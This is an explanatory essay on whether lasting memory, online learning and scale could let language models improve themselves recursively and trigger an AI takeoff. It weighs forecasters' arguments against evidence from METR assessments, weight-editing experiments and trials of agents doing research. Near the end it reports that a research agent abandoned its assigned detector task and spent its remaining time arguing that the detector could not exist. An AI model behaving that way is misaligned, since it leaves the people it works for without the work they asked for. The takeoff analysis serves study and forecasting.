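# Are memory, online learning and scale all that language models lack for recursive self-improvement and takeoff?

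## How language models learn, and what takeoff means

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one word or word fragment at a time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are language models, with software around them that lets them search the web, run code and work through long tasks. Their makers now use them to help build the next models. This has revived an old idea in AI, that machines good enough at designing machines would improve themselves faster and faster. How close current models are to doing this depends a good deal on how they learn and when they stop learning.

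### From training to use

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes them as the strengths of the connections in a network. Each weight controls how strongly the activity of one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

In the first stage, pretraining, a training program feeds the model passages from an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text.

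The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes whole attempts at a task and its weights are adjusted according to how well the attempts score. Developers use scores based on human preferences mainly to shape how the model behaves towards users. For mathematics and programming, they can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a checker scores each attempt. Suppose the task is to repair faulty software. The model makes eight attempts, the checker runs the software's tests on each, and two pass. The training program then makes the steps in those two attempts more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. This requires a checker but no example of a correct repair. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that training on self-generated material works where answers can be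 checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot.

After training, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model, so every user gets the same weights. As Transformer points out, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change them. Developers have reasons to keep the weights fixed. If every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could train it to be racist, and even well-meant updates could erase earlier training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, adds that if a model keeps changing after release, the safety tests run beforehand may no longer hold.

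### Where a correction goes

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a company's first-quarter sales, and the model uses January to March. The user replies that the company's fiscal year begins in April.

The reply enters the context window, which is the text the model can consider at once. The model computes each next word from everything in the window, so its first-quarter summaries cover April to June for the rest of the session. This is called in-context learning, because the model improves by using what is in the window while its weights stay the same. Transformer dates the first demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Windows have grown a great deal since then, and several companies offer one to two million tokens (word fragments). Two million tokens is about 25 novels. But the window empties when the session ends. The next session starts from the same weights with no trace of the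 correction, so the model goes back to starting the first quarter in January.

A user's correction is lost when the session ends unless something has saved it. The software around the model may write "financial year starts in April" to a file and put that line back into the context window next time. Such notes, files and databases are called external memory, and they are why some assistants appear to remember their users. Claude, for example, has a separate database of information from past chats, which it can consult much like an attached file. The correction then outlasts the session, but only as text that the software must find and the model must process again. The company might also add the conversation to the training data of a later model. The correction would then influence that model's weights, months later and mixed with much other data, but not the weights of the model that the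 user corrected.

With online learning, the system would instead update its weights from experience as it arrives during use. After a successful update, the model would answer "April" with an empty context window and no notes. Continual learning is a broader term for any way a system keeps learning throughout its life without losing earlier abilities.

A new employee's first month illustrates the differences between in-context learning, external memory, online learning and continual learning. In a meeting, she hears that the financial year begins in April, and she gets the quarters right for the rest of the meeting because the remark is fresh in her mind. This corresponds to in-context learning. She also writes it in a notebook and looks it up a few days later, which corresponds to external memory. After three weeks of preparing reports, she no longer looks anything up, and she has picked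 up things nobody told her, such as which branch tends to send in wrong figures. Practice has changed her, as online learning would change a model's weights. If she learns the reports and then the payroll, and can still do the bookkeeping she knew when she arrived, she is learning continually. If learning the payroll made her forget the bookkeeping, that would be the equivalent of online learning without continual learning. An employee with a poor memory and a good notebook might also learn continually with little change in her head, at least in work where everything that matters can be written down.

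Sources disagree about how much work is like that, and the disagreement affects the terms they use. Transformer says that learning, at its core, means changing the weights. It likens Claude, with its database, to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Chen and colleagues take a broader view and count changes to a model's notes, tools and instructions as a form of self-improvement. They observe that such changes can accumulate indefinitely, whereas the weight updates that some experimental systems make during use last only for a session.

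### From Good's argument to the present use of the term

The idea that machines might improve themselves without limit goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; most later writers date it to 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the central passage, reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good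 concluded, in a line that Gizmodo quotes, that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

The argument leaves open most of what people now debate. It starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it gives little guidance on systems that are very good at programming but mediocre at choosing what to work on. It also does not establish how much better each new machine would be, or how long it would take to design. Each improvement could be smaller and slower to arrive than the last, which would be consistent with every step of the argument but would not be an "explosion". Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later took up this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which analyzes growth rates in terms of the return a system gets when it reinvests its intelligence in producing more intelligence. Yudkowsky also popularized the term "recursive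 self-improvement", according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

AI companies have since adopted the term, often abbreviated as RSI, but disagree on what it means. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press report in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times) that some companies apply it to any process in which AI helps improve models, and others only to a fully autonomous one. In the broad sense, it has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told them that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

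Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" strictly, for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It traces a sequence from chatbots that supply snippets of code, through agents that write whole files, to present agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. It gives no date for the last stage, "closing the loop". Google's co-founder Sergey Brin used the term more loosely in October 2026 when he said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning that Google's researchers and its models were working together on the next models. The Random Archivist reports his remark in *2027*, a personal blog.

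OpenAI treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the terms "progress toward RSI", "rapid RSI" and "full RSI". It reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI also rates its models on a scale for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first model rated "High" that the company made available to outside users, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The rating describes the model's capabilities and does not mean that it has built a successor.

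*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls the two readings weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the material for more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which the essay says has never happened, as far as anyone knows. The distinction is useful for deciding who is in control, which is the essay's subject. It is less helpful for understanding takeoff, because it sorts cases by who does the work and leaves out whether the gains build on each other.

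*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, gives a better definition for that purpose: turning gains in an AI system into a stronger capacity to produce later gains. From here on, recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI in this way, with or without people taking part. A coding tool does not qualify if each version saves every engineer the same hour a day. Nor does a model that revises a draft twenty times against a fixed marking scheme, because it improves the draft without getting better at revising. Wen finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but does not find that they do so at a reliably increasing pace.

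This definition also distinguishes recursive self-improvement from learning on the job, though Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* conflates the two. A bookkeeping assistant that learned its clients' habits through online learning would not make any AI system better at building AI. Conversely, a model whose weights never change could write the code and generate the training data for a stronger successor, which could then do the same. Learning on the job therefore matters for takeoff only if AI research cannot be done well without it.

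### Speed, autonomy and acceleration

Three claims about AI and AI research often travel together: that AI speeds up the research, that AI does the research alone, and that each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Only the claim about successive rounds describes a takeoff, a period in which AI progress accelerates strongly because AI itself drives it. (Some writers call a very sudden one "foom", a coinage that Der Spiegel (2026) traces to 2008.)

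Suppose a company needs twelve months to produce each new generation of models, and each generation is an equal step up in ability. AI assistance then cuts the interval to six months. If every later generation also takes six months, the company has permanently doubled its speed, but this is not a takeoff. In a takeoff, the interval would keep shrinking, to three months and then to six weeks. Replacing every human researcher with AI would not guarantee this, because experiments take time on the available chips, and the interval might drop to three months and stay there. Intervals could also keep shrinking for some time while humans still choose the research directions. Takeoff depends on whether the ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

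*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, cites economic models in which automated research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate of progress.

Even if AI did all the work of improving AI, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that as AI does more of the work "it gets faster", because AI operates much more quickly than humans. That is a good reason to expect a gain each time AI takes over another part of the work, but once AI does all of it, any further acceleration needs another source. Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog a passage, apparently written by Anthropic, according to which Claude will discover "compute multipliers" (methods that get more out of the same computing power) entirely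 by itself, and so their number will grow "faster and faster". That may happen, but it doesn't follow from Claude working by itself, since the multipliers may become harder to find.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of what is happening inside a leading company. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the increase to AI. This supports the claim about speed, but outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic whose response appears in ETV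 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarizes METR's view as that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and that the pace could by default accelerate further.

Comparing two periods shows only one increase in speed, which could be the start of a takeoff or a lasting but limited speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Hyperdimensional notes that companies have also enormously expanded the compute they use to run their models, including those that do research. Some of the increase may therefore be due to spending, which cannot double indefinitely.

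Current language models learn during training and can use whatever is in their context window, but from one task to the next they keep only what software has saved for them. Suppose a developer gave such a model a lasting memory, let it update its weights from its own work, and trained a larger version with more compute. Would it then start a takeoff, improving AI in rounds that each came faster than the last? It might still fail because it makes too many mistakes over long tasks, because it learns too little from new data, or because each further improvement takes more effort than the previous one made possible.

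## The argument that only a few obstacles remain

Some forecasters think that lasting memory, online learning and more scale could be enough to start a takeoff. Their reasons differ, but they fit together into one argument with five premises:

1. Models already have, or nearly have, the skills that AI research needs.
2. A short list of obstacles stops them from doing the research: they lack lasting memory and online learning, and they need more scale.
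3. Developers can remove each of these obstacles with methods that are known or close at hand.
4. A model that learns on the job can then close every other gap by itself, including its unreliability on long tasks.
5. The research it does speeds up further research enough to cause a takeoff.

For example, a company's new training method might make its models worse at handling long documents. A current model can write test programs, run them and interpret the results, which is most of what finding the fault requires (premise 1). But it has no record of last week's tests unless something saved one, it doesn't get better at finding faults with practice, and it may be too small to notice a subtle pattern (premise 2). Engineers add the memory, learning and size it lacks (premise 3). The model still wastes days on badly chosen tests, but it now learns from them, and after a few months it chooses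 well (premise 4). It then finds faults in training methods, including the ones it learns by, faster than people can, so each later fault takes less time to find (premise 5).

People who accept this argument tend to expect a takeoff soon because they think it requires neither a replacement for language models nor a new theory of intelligence.

### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, makes an early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*. He uses the word "unhobbling" for changes that let a model apply abilities it already has. He compares earlier models to a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Developers then had models write out their intermediate steps, and he estimates that this simple change could help as much with mathematics and reasoning as a more than tenfold increase in effective training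 compute.

A latent skill is an ability that a model has but does not show until someone prompts, equips or lightly trains it. Aschenbrenner's best evidence for latent skill comes from METR's tests of models working as agents. GPT-4 with only its pretraining succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released, which had further training, succeeded on 20%, and better training, tools and surrounding software later raised this to nearly 40%. The pretrained model was the same throughout, so the whole improvement came from what developers did after pretraining. It is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from latent skill, because the later training may also have taught the model new skills.

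Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that language models had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, could not work on a project for days, and knew little about the company they were working for. He expected fairly modest changes to fix most of this. Long context windows might bring a model up to date on a company's affairs, much as a new employee reads the files and talks to colleagues. A small amount of reinforcement learning might teach it to plan and to correct its own errors, since it "already has most of the raw capabilities". He expected the resulting models to resemble remote employees by 2027, and some could do AI research. Hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in one year. He also allowed that progress might stall for lack of training data, or that attempts to remove these limitations might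 produce nothing beyond expert chatbots.

Developers have since removed some of these obstacles. Dwarkesh Patel expects slower progress than Aschenbrenner did, but his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast described models that break a problem down, detect an unproductive line of reasoning and correct themselves. Agents now work for hours at a time. This progress supports premise 3 because it did not require replacing language models.

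The same history makes premise 2 look less secure. Online learning was not on Aschenbrenner's list. He hoped that long context windows would let a model get up to speed on a job, as a new employee does in the first month. Patel found that models with long windows still lost what they had picked up about his preferences when a session ended, and he came to see the lack of continual learning as the main problem. If the list of missing abilities changed this much in a year, the current list may be incomplete too.

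### Memory and executive function

Seth Herd, whose background is in cognitive neuroscience, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing language models with human minds. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, he likens a language model on its own to a person with superb automatic command of language but no goals, senses, memory of events or executive function. Executive function is the ability to direct one's own thinking by keeping to a goal, noticing when an approach is failing and switching to another. Herd proposes a cognitive architecture, in which software uses the model as a "cognitive engine" and adds components for the abilities it lacks. The best-known example of such an architecture is AutoGPT, an early program that set a GPT model to work on a goal step by step.

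Herd expects the added abilities to strengthen one another, as they do in people. A researcher whose training runs keep crashing might have a good memory but poor executive function. She could list every crash but would still start the next run in the same way. If she had good executive function but no memory, she would stop and rethink each time, then repeat the mistake a week later. With both, she would work out the cause once and check for it from then on. If models are like this, adding memory alone might help only a little, while adding both might help a great deal.

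Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that AI agents need memory. He compares them to an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns which errors are common. The worker's supervisor has to write ever longer instructions to cover every special case, and Herd reports that developers find instructing AI agents just as maddening. He names three ways to give agents memory: summarizing what is in the context window, storing notes and retrieving them, and training the weights on new material. He sees "no breakthroughs needed or obvious roadblocks" for any of them, which is premise 3 applied to memory.

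He also found that memory was not the main obstacle at the time. Agents were too poor at unfamiliar tasks to manage their own memory, and in the projects he knew of, developers decided what the agents learned.

Some experimental evidence supports treating memory and executive function as separate needs. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave language models psychological tests of working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind. The models beat typical human scores on most of these tests, but models with larger working memory did not do better on tests of flexibility and control of attention. The two reasoning models tested did not fully overcome this weakness. This suggests that a larger working memory will not by itself give a model control over how it uses information. The study covers only what a model can hold in mind during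 a test, so it doesn't show what a memory lasting weeks would add, or whether a model could learn better control through practice.

People acquire executive function slowly and painfully, through years of trial and error, and Herd thinks a model that kept learning might acquire it in the same way. Developers would then have to give the model only enough executive function to start learning.

### Automated adaptation

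Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, puts the same idea more generally. When a model does badly at a task today, researchers at an AI company can usually improve it by collecting or inventing practice tasks, finding a way to score the attempts, training the model on them and testing the result. In automated adaptation, the model would do all of this itself. Nesov holds that this would "potentially" be enough for a takeoff, provided that it worked as well as a leading AI company concentrating on a single job for some time. The model could then apply it to each task it did badly, one after another.

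Adaptation itself consists of tasks such as inventing good exercises and judging answers. The model could train itself on these too, and each improvement would help it adapt to everything else. In Nesov's version of the argument, this is how learning on the job leads to recursive self-improvement.

Nesov's main evidence is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard. Contestants have to write proofs, which are harder to check automatically than numerical answers. Nesov concludes that the methods researchers now apply by hand can bring a model to the level of the best people in any sufficiently narrow field, even one where feedback is informal. If he is right, developers only need to automate a process that already works. But extending the result from mathematics to any narrow field is a large step, because Olympiad mathematics has decades of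 past problems and proofs that an expert can mark the same day, and few fields have both.

Herd agreed with Nesov that continual learning might be the missing piece, because it could fill any gap. He added that it might become dangerous without working much better than existing systems do, and that it could go from useful but limited to good enough for a takeoff in a few months. But he put much of his trust in the software around the model. He cited Google's co-scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses, as a sign that software can supply some of the judgement that models lack, by prompting them to criticize and revise their own ideas. Nesov replied that his case depended on the olympiad results and on new servers with enough memory to run much larger models, not on such software.

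Herd and Nesov rely on different evidence, so one could be wrong and the other right. If elaborate software stopped adding much to what models can do, that would weaken Herd's argument but hardly affect Nesov's. If the training that worked for olympiad problems failed in fields with slower feedback, Nesov would lose his main reason for thinking that only automation remains.

Nesov later distinguished between two kinds of learning on the job. In the first, a model picks up the facts and habits of its workplace about as deeply as pretraining teaches things. He thinks this could be worth a lot of money and could displace many workers without bringing a takeoff much closer. In the second, a model sets up reinforcement learning for itself and becomes expert at things it could not do before. For example, the first kind would let an assistant learn which colleague to ask about a failed experiment,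 while the second would make it better at designing experiments. Herd expects even the first kind to make agents more competent at everything and to move them towards recursive self-improvement, though more slowly. On Nesov's view, a company could truthfully announce that its model learns continually even if premise 4 is false of that model.

### Why premise 4 carries the most weight

Without premise 4, the list of obstacles in premise 2 has to be complete. If AI research requires ten abilities that models lack, and developers have an independent 90% chance of supplying each one, the chance that they supply all ten is only about 35%. An eleventh ability that nobody had thought of would lower it further.

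If premise 4 is true, nobody has to know what the ten abilities are. Developers need to remove only the obstacles to automated adaptation, and the model finds and removes the rest. Premise 1 also becomes easier to satisfy, because a model that nearly has the skills of a researcher can learn the ones it lacks. Critics often object by naming something else that models do badly, such as judging which research projects are worth pursuing. Someone who accepts premise 4 can agree that models do this badly and reply that they will learn to do it well.

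So the argument also has little other support if premise 4 is false. Unreliability is the most important case. Suppose that a model often loses track of its goal on the third day of a project. According to premise 4, it could find where each failed project went wrong, build exercises around those points and train on them until the failures stopped. If it can't do this, someone else has to fix the unreliability, which becomes an obstacle again along with everything else that premise 4 had ruled out.

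### A weaker claim

Some forecasters who expect a lot from scale think that language models need to scale only far enough to start fixing their own worst flaws and helping with the next round of scaling. They do not expect scale alone to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Once models could help in this way, progress would be much faster than with human labour alone, because models work fast and can run in many copies. Online learning could be one of the fixes, so models would not need it before they started improving themselves.

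The obvious objection is that helping with research is much less than doing it. Suppose a 30-day project consists of 10 days of programming and 20 days of thinking up ideas and waiting for training runs. A model that programs ten times faster would cut the project to 21 days. Even instant programming would leave 20 days, a speed-up of 50%. To speed up the project further, models would have to come up with ideas worth testing or reduce the number of training runs needed.

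Defenders of the weaker claim can reply that a model able to do long routine tasks could speed up progress without doing any research, by earning enough money to pay for a round of scaling that no company could otherwise afford. That might well happen, but the acceleration would then come from spending, and it would last only as long as each round of scaling earned enough to pay for a larger one.

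A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, used similar reasoning in a reply to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay. Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. The co-author gives even odds that this will happen by the end of 2028, assuming that AI will first become superhuman at programming and speed up the search for better algorithms, so that an invention we might expect in 2032 arrives years earlier. This reverses the order in the five-premise argument, because automated research now produces online learning instead of being made possible by it. Models that still forget everything between sessions would have to be good enough to do the inventing, so this version depends more on premise 1 and on reliability, and less on premise 4.

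### Learning in many jobs at once

Patel describes a route to something like a takeoff in which AI does no AI research. Once models can learn on the job, companies will use copies of them throughout the economy, for work such as bookkeeping, video editing and handling insurance claims. People can pass on only a small part of what they learn at work, but copies of a model could in principle combine everything they had learned, so that a single AI would be "learning how to do every single job in the world". Ten thousand copies working for one week would gather about 190 years of experience, and every copy could start the next week with all of it. Patel thinks such an AI might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, without further progress in algorithms. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

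This route does not depend on premise 1, since no model has to be good at AI research, or on premise 5. But it requires a demanding kind of online learning. The copies would have to learn from ordinary work, where few results can be checked automatically, and the developer would have to merge thousands of different sets of lessons without one erasing another.

It is also less clear that progress would keep accelerating. At first it probably would, because a more capable AI would get more jobs and so more experience. But the number of jobs is limited, and once copies are working in nearly all of them, more experience would come mainly from repeating familiar work, which teaches less. Ability might rise a great deal and then level off, unless the AI applied what it had learned to AI research.

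Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, accepts that such an AI could become superintelligent fast but points out that learning might take a lot of computation. He estimates that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, and he expected AI companies to soon use 10²⁷ operations to train one model, about 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as much as the best people do from the same experience, with about the same computation, companies would already have enough compute for vastly superhuman AI. Greenblatt concludes that models will either learn less from each experience or need more computation to match people. In the second case, pooling the lessons of a million copies could require too much computation to happen quickly.

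Patel accepts that learning on the job would have enormous consequences, but he disputes premise 3, that the methods are close at hand, and expects early versions to be limited. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he notes that AI companies buy training exercises that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job, and that if they are not, AI with the general abilities of a person is not imminent. The purchases are weaker evidence than he suggests, since a company might well pay for skills it can sell this year even if it expected better learning the year after.

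### From closing gaps to takeoff

Nesov's word "potentially" covers several conditions. To close a gap, a model has to detect that it is failing, find or make something to practise on, judge its attempts correctly, and learn from them without losing other abilities. Greenblatt stresses that a model has to be able to tell good work from bad even while training rewards it for work that merely looks good. In software repair, tests can check thousands of attempts an hour. In choosing a research direction, evaluating one choice may take a year and an expensive training run, so a model that needs hundreds of examples would never get enough. Automated adaptation can be tried on both skills, but it might work only for software repair.

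Premise 4 also risks being circular. Learning on the job is supposed to make a model competent, but Herd found agents too incompetent to direct their own learning. A model that misjudges why it failed will practise the wrong thing and may end up worse. Human researchers could break the circle by training a model in the skills of adaptation until it was good enough to continue alone. Until then, people still have to choose the exercises and check the results. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether memory, online learning and the next increase in scale will together be enough to bring a model to that point, and the argument gives no reason to think they will.

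Suppose a model does close every gap between itself and a good human researcher. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) rejects the usual inference that superintelligence in every field arrives soon after AI research is automated, which he calls almost the default story of AI progress. The narrower inference in premise 5, from closing gaps to accelerating research, also needs an extra assumption, because a model that matched human researchers might give a company only a single lasting speed-up.

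Nesov would answer that the model also gets better at closing gaps. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the gaps get harder. Suppose the first gap takes 30 days to close, and each success cuts the time needed for a gap of the same difficulty by 10%. If all gaps are equally hard, the times are 30 days, 27 days, 24 days and so on, and the model could close any number of them within 300 days. If each gap is 15% harder than the last, the times rise slowly, from 30 days to about 31 and then 32. In both cases the model closes every gap it meets, as premise 4 requires, but its progress accelerates only in the first.

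## Do models already have the skills of an AI researcher?

People who accept premise 1 tend to think that models have the skills of an AI researcher in latent form, and that these only need bringing out. They rarely claim that models can already do AI research on their own. A latent skill is one that better prompts or tools can bring out, while an added skill is one that a model cannot show until it is trained to. If a model solves an equation but writes the answer in a form that the checker rejects, and a line in the prompt about the format fixes this, the skill was latent. A model whose training data contained no Hungarian cannot translate from it, and no prompt short of a textbook will help. Automated researchers may be a few adjustments away if the skills they need are latent, but if training has to add those skills, developers must first find data and feedback for each one.

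### A large gain from a small edit

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues published "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming", which reports an unusually clear case of latent skill. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the roughly 800 million weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Astra changed 131,072 of them, or 0.016%, without running any training. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

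The technology site iXBT explains where the gain came from in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) ("Like gene editing for neural networks"). Before the edit, Qwen kept repeating fragments of its own reasoning, and 93% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra studied Qwen's answers to practice problems, traced the looping to one direction in the weights of two layers, and corrected it. Afterwards, only 33.1% of answers hit the limit. The share of answers that Qwen finished rose by about 60 percentage points and the share it got right rose by 40, so ending the loops is more than enough to account for the improvement.

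Two other results support this reading. Qwen's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21% to 62.3%, although the practice problems were all mathematical. When the MIT team tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model that hardly ever looped, its mathematics did not improve significantly. Gemma had plenty of room to improve if such edits could teach mathematics, but its mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that a local edit could remove. The Czech site Root.cz also concludes that Astra mainly removed a fault and did not teach Qwen new mathematics.

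*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes something similar, in an experiment where strong models edited weaker ones for particular tasks. Most of the edits wrote into the weights the same kind of internal signal that worked examples in a context window produce, so they made permanent an effect that a prompt could already produce.

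The MIT experiment is also a small example of a model doing AI research, since Astra found the fault and devised the repair. It is unclear how much skill this took. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks it likely that Astra could do it only because its training covered earlier experiments in which people had done the same. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that an editor may find a successful edit by search, without understanding the network. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the language model that does the editing with a fixed procedure, and applies it to language models of up to 27 billion weights. If a fixed procedure can make useful edits, then a model's ability to make them is weak evidence that it has a researcher's insight.

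*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a broader test, gave leading models 42 tasks in reading, repairing and writing weights. The models could read small networks and write working controllers for simple tasks, but they could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 on the full set. Qwen's looping may have been an unusually easy fault to repair, and that possibility matters when interpreting *Self-WSP* (2026), which describes a model that edits its own weights.

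### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Most of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came with reinforcement learning, so it matters whether this training teaches models anything new or only makes them use what they already had. Researchers have tried to find out with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

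pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 60%, the training has made a latent skill show up more often. If the model had instead failed every one of a great many attempts before training, the training would seem to have added the skill.

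Yue and colleagues applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared pretrained models with versions of the same models that had also undergone reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The versions with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the hundreds, the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them. This can happen when training concentrates a model on fewer approaches. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 90% on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two. Average success on one attempt rises from 10% to 72%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the other will solve only eight.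 Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly made models more likely to use reasoning that the pretrained models could already produce.

Lucky guesses can distort the test. Answers in one mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning and found that some of the pretrained models' correct answers were supported by valid solutions.

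Researchers at Nvidia replied with *ProRL* (2025). They suspected that earlier experiments had trained too briefly and on too few kinds of task, so they trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed at every attempt, but on some mathematics problems that the original already handled well, pass@k hardly improved or even fell. The original model had also learned from the written reasoning of a much larger model, so this was not a clean comparison with pretraining alone.

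The findings are compatible. Brief training on problems that a model sometimes solves mainly makes it succeed more often, while longer and more varied training can teach a small model to solve problems it never solved before. The dispute was still open for the largest models in late 2026, because outsiders would need the pretrained-only version of Astra to settle it, and OpenAI has not published that version. Astra has proved conjectures that nobody had proved before, so it cannot have recalled those proofs from its training data. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) points out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, which Astra could have learned in pretraining.

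For a company that wants automated researchers, being able to recognise good attempts may matter more than how often the model succeeds. If a checker exists, a model that succeeds 1% of the time is already useful, because the company can run a thousand attempts and keep the ten or so that work. Ten good research plans among a thousand are much less useful if an expert needs a day to judge each plan.

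### Engineering

Suppose a company wants its models to admit when they don't know something. Someone has to choose this problem over others that also need attention. Someone has to design the experiments by deciding what data to train on, what to compare the result with and how many tests would be convincing. The engineering work is writing the code and keeping the training runs going. The team then has to judge whether the results support the idea or whether to drop it.

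The best evidence on engineering comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team obtained the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so no agent could look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was given to work from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, a separate budget for experiments, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

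The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The engineering results therefore support premise 1 more strongly than most of these experts had predicted.

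### Designing experiments

The same two papers failed as research. Reviewers scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the human authors' starting ideas, but the agents tested them on small handmade or synthetic datasets and dropped them when those tests failed. The personas agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline, spent the rest of its time arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

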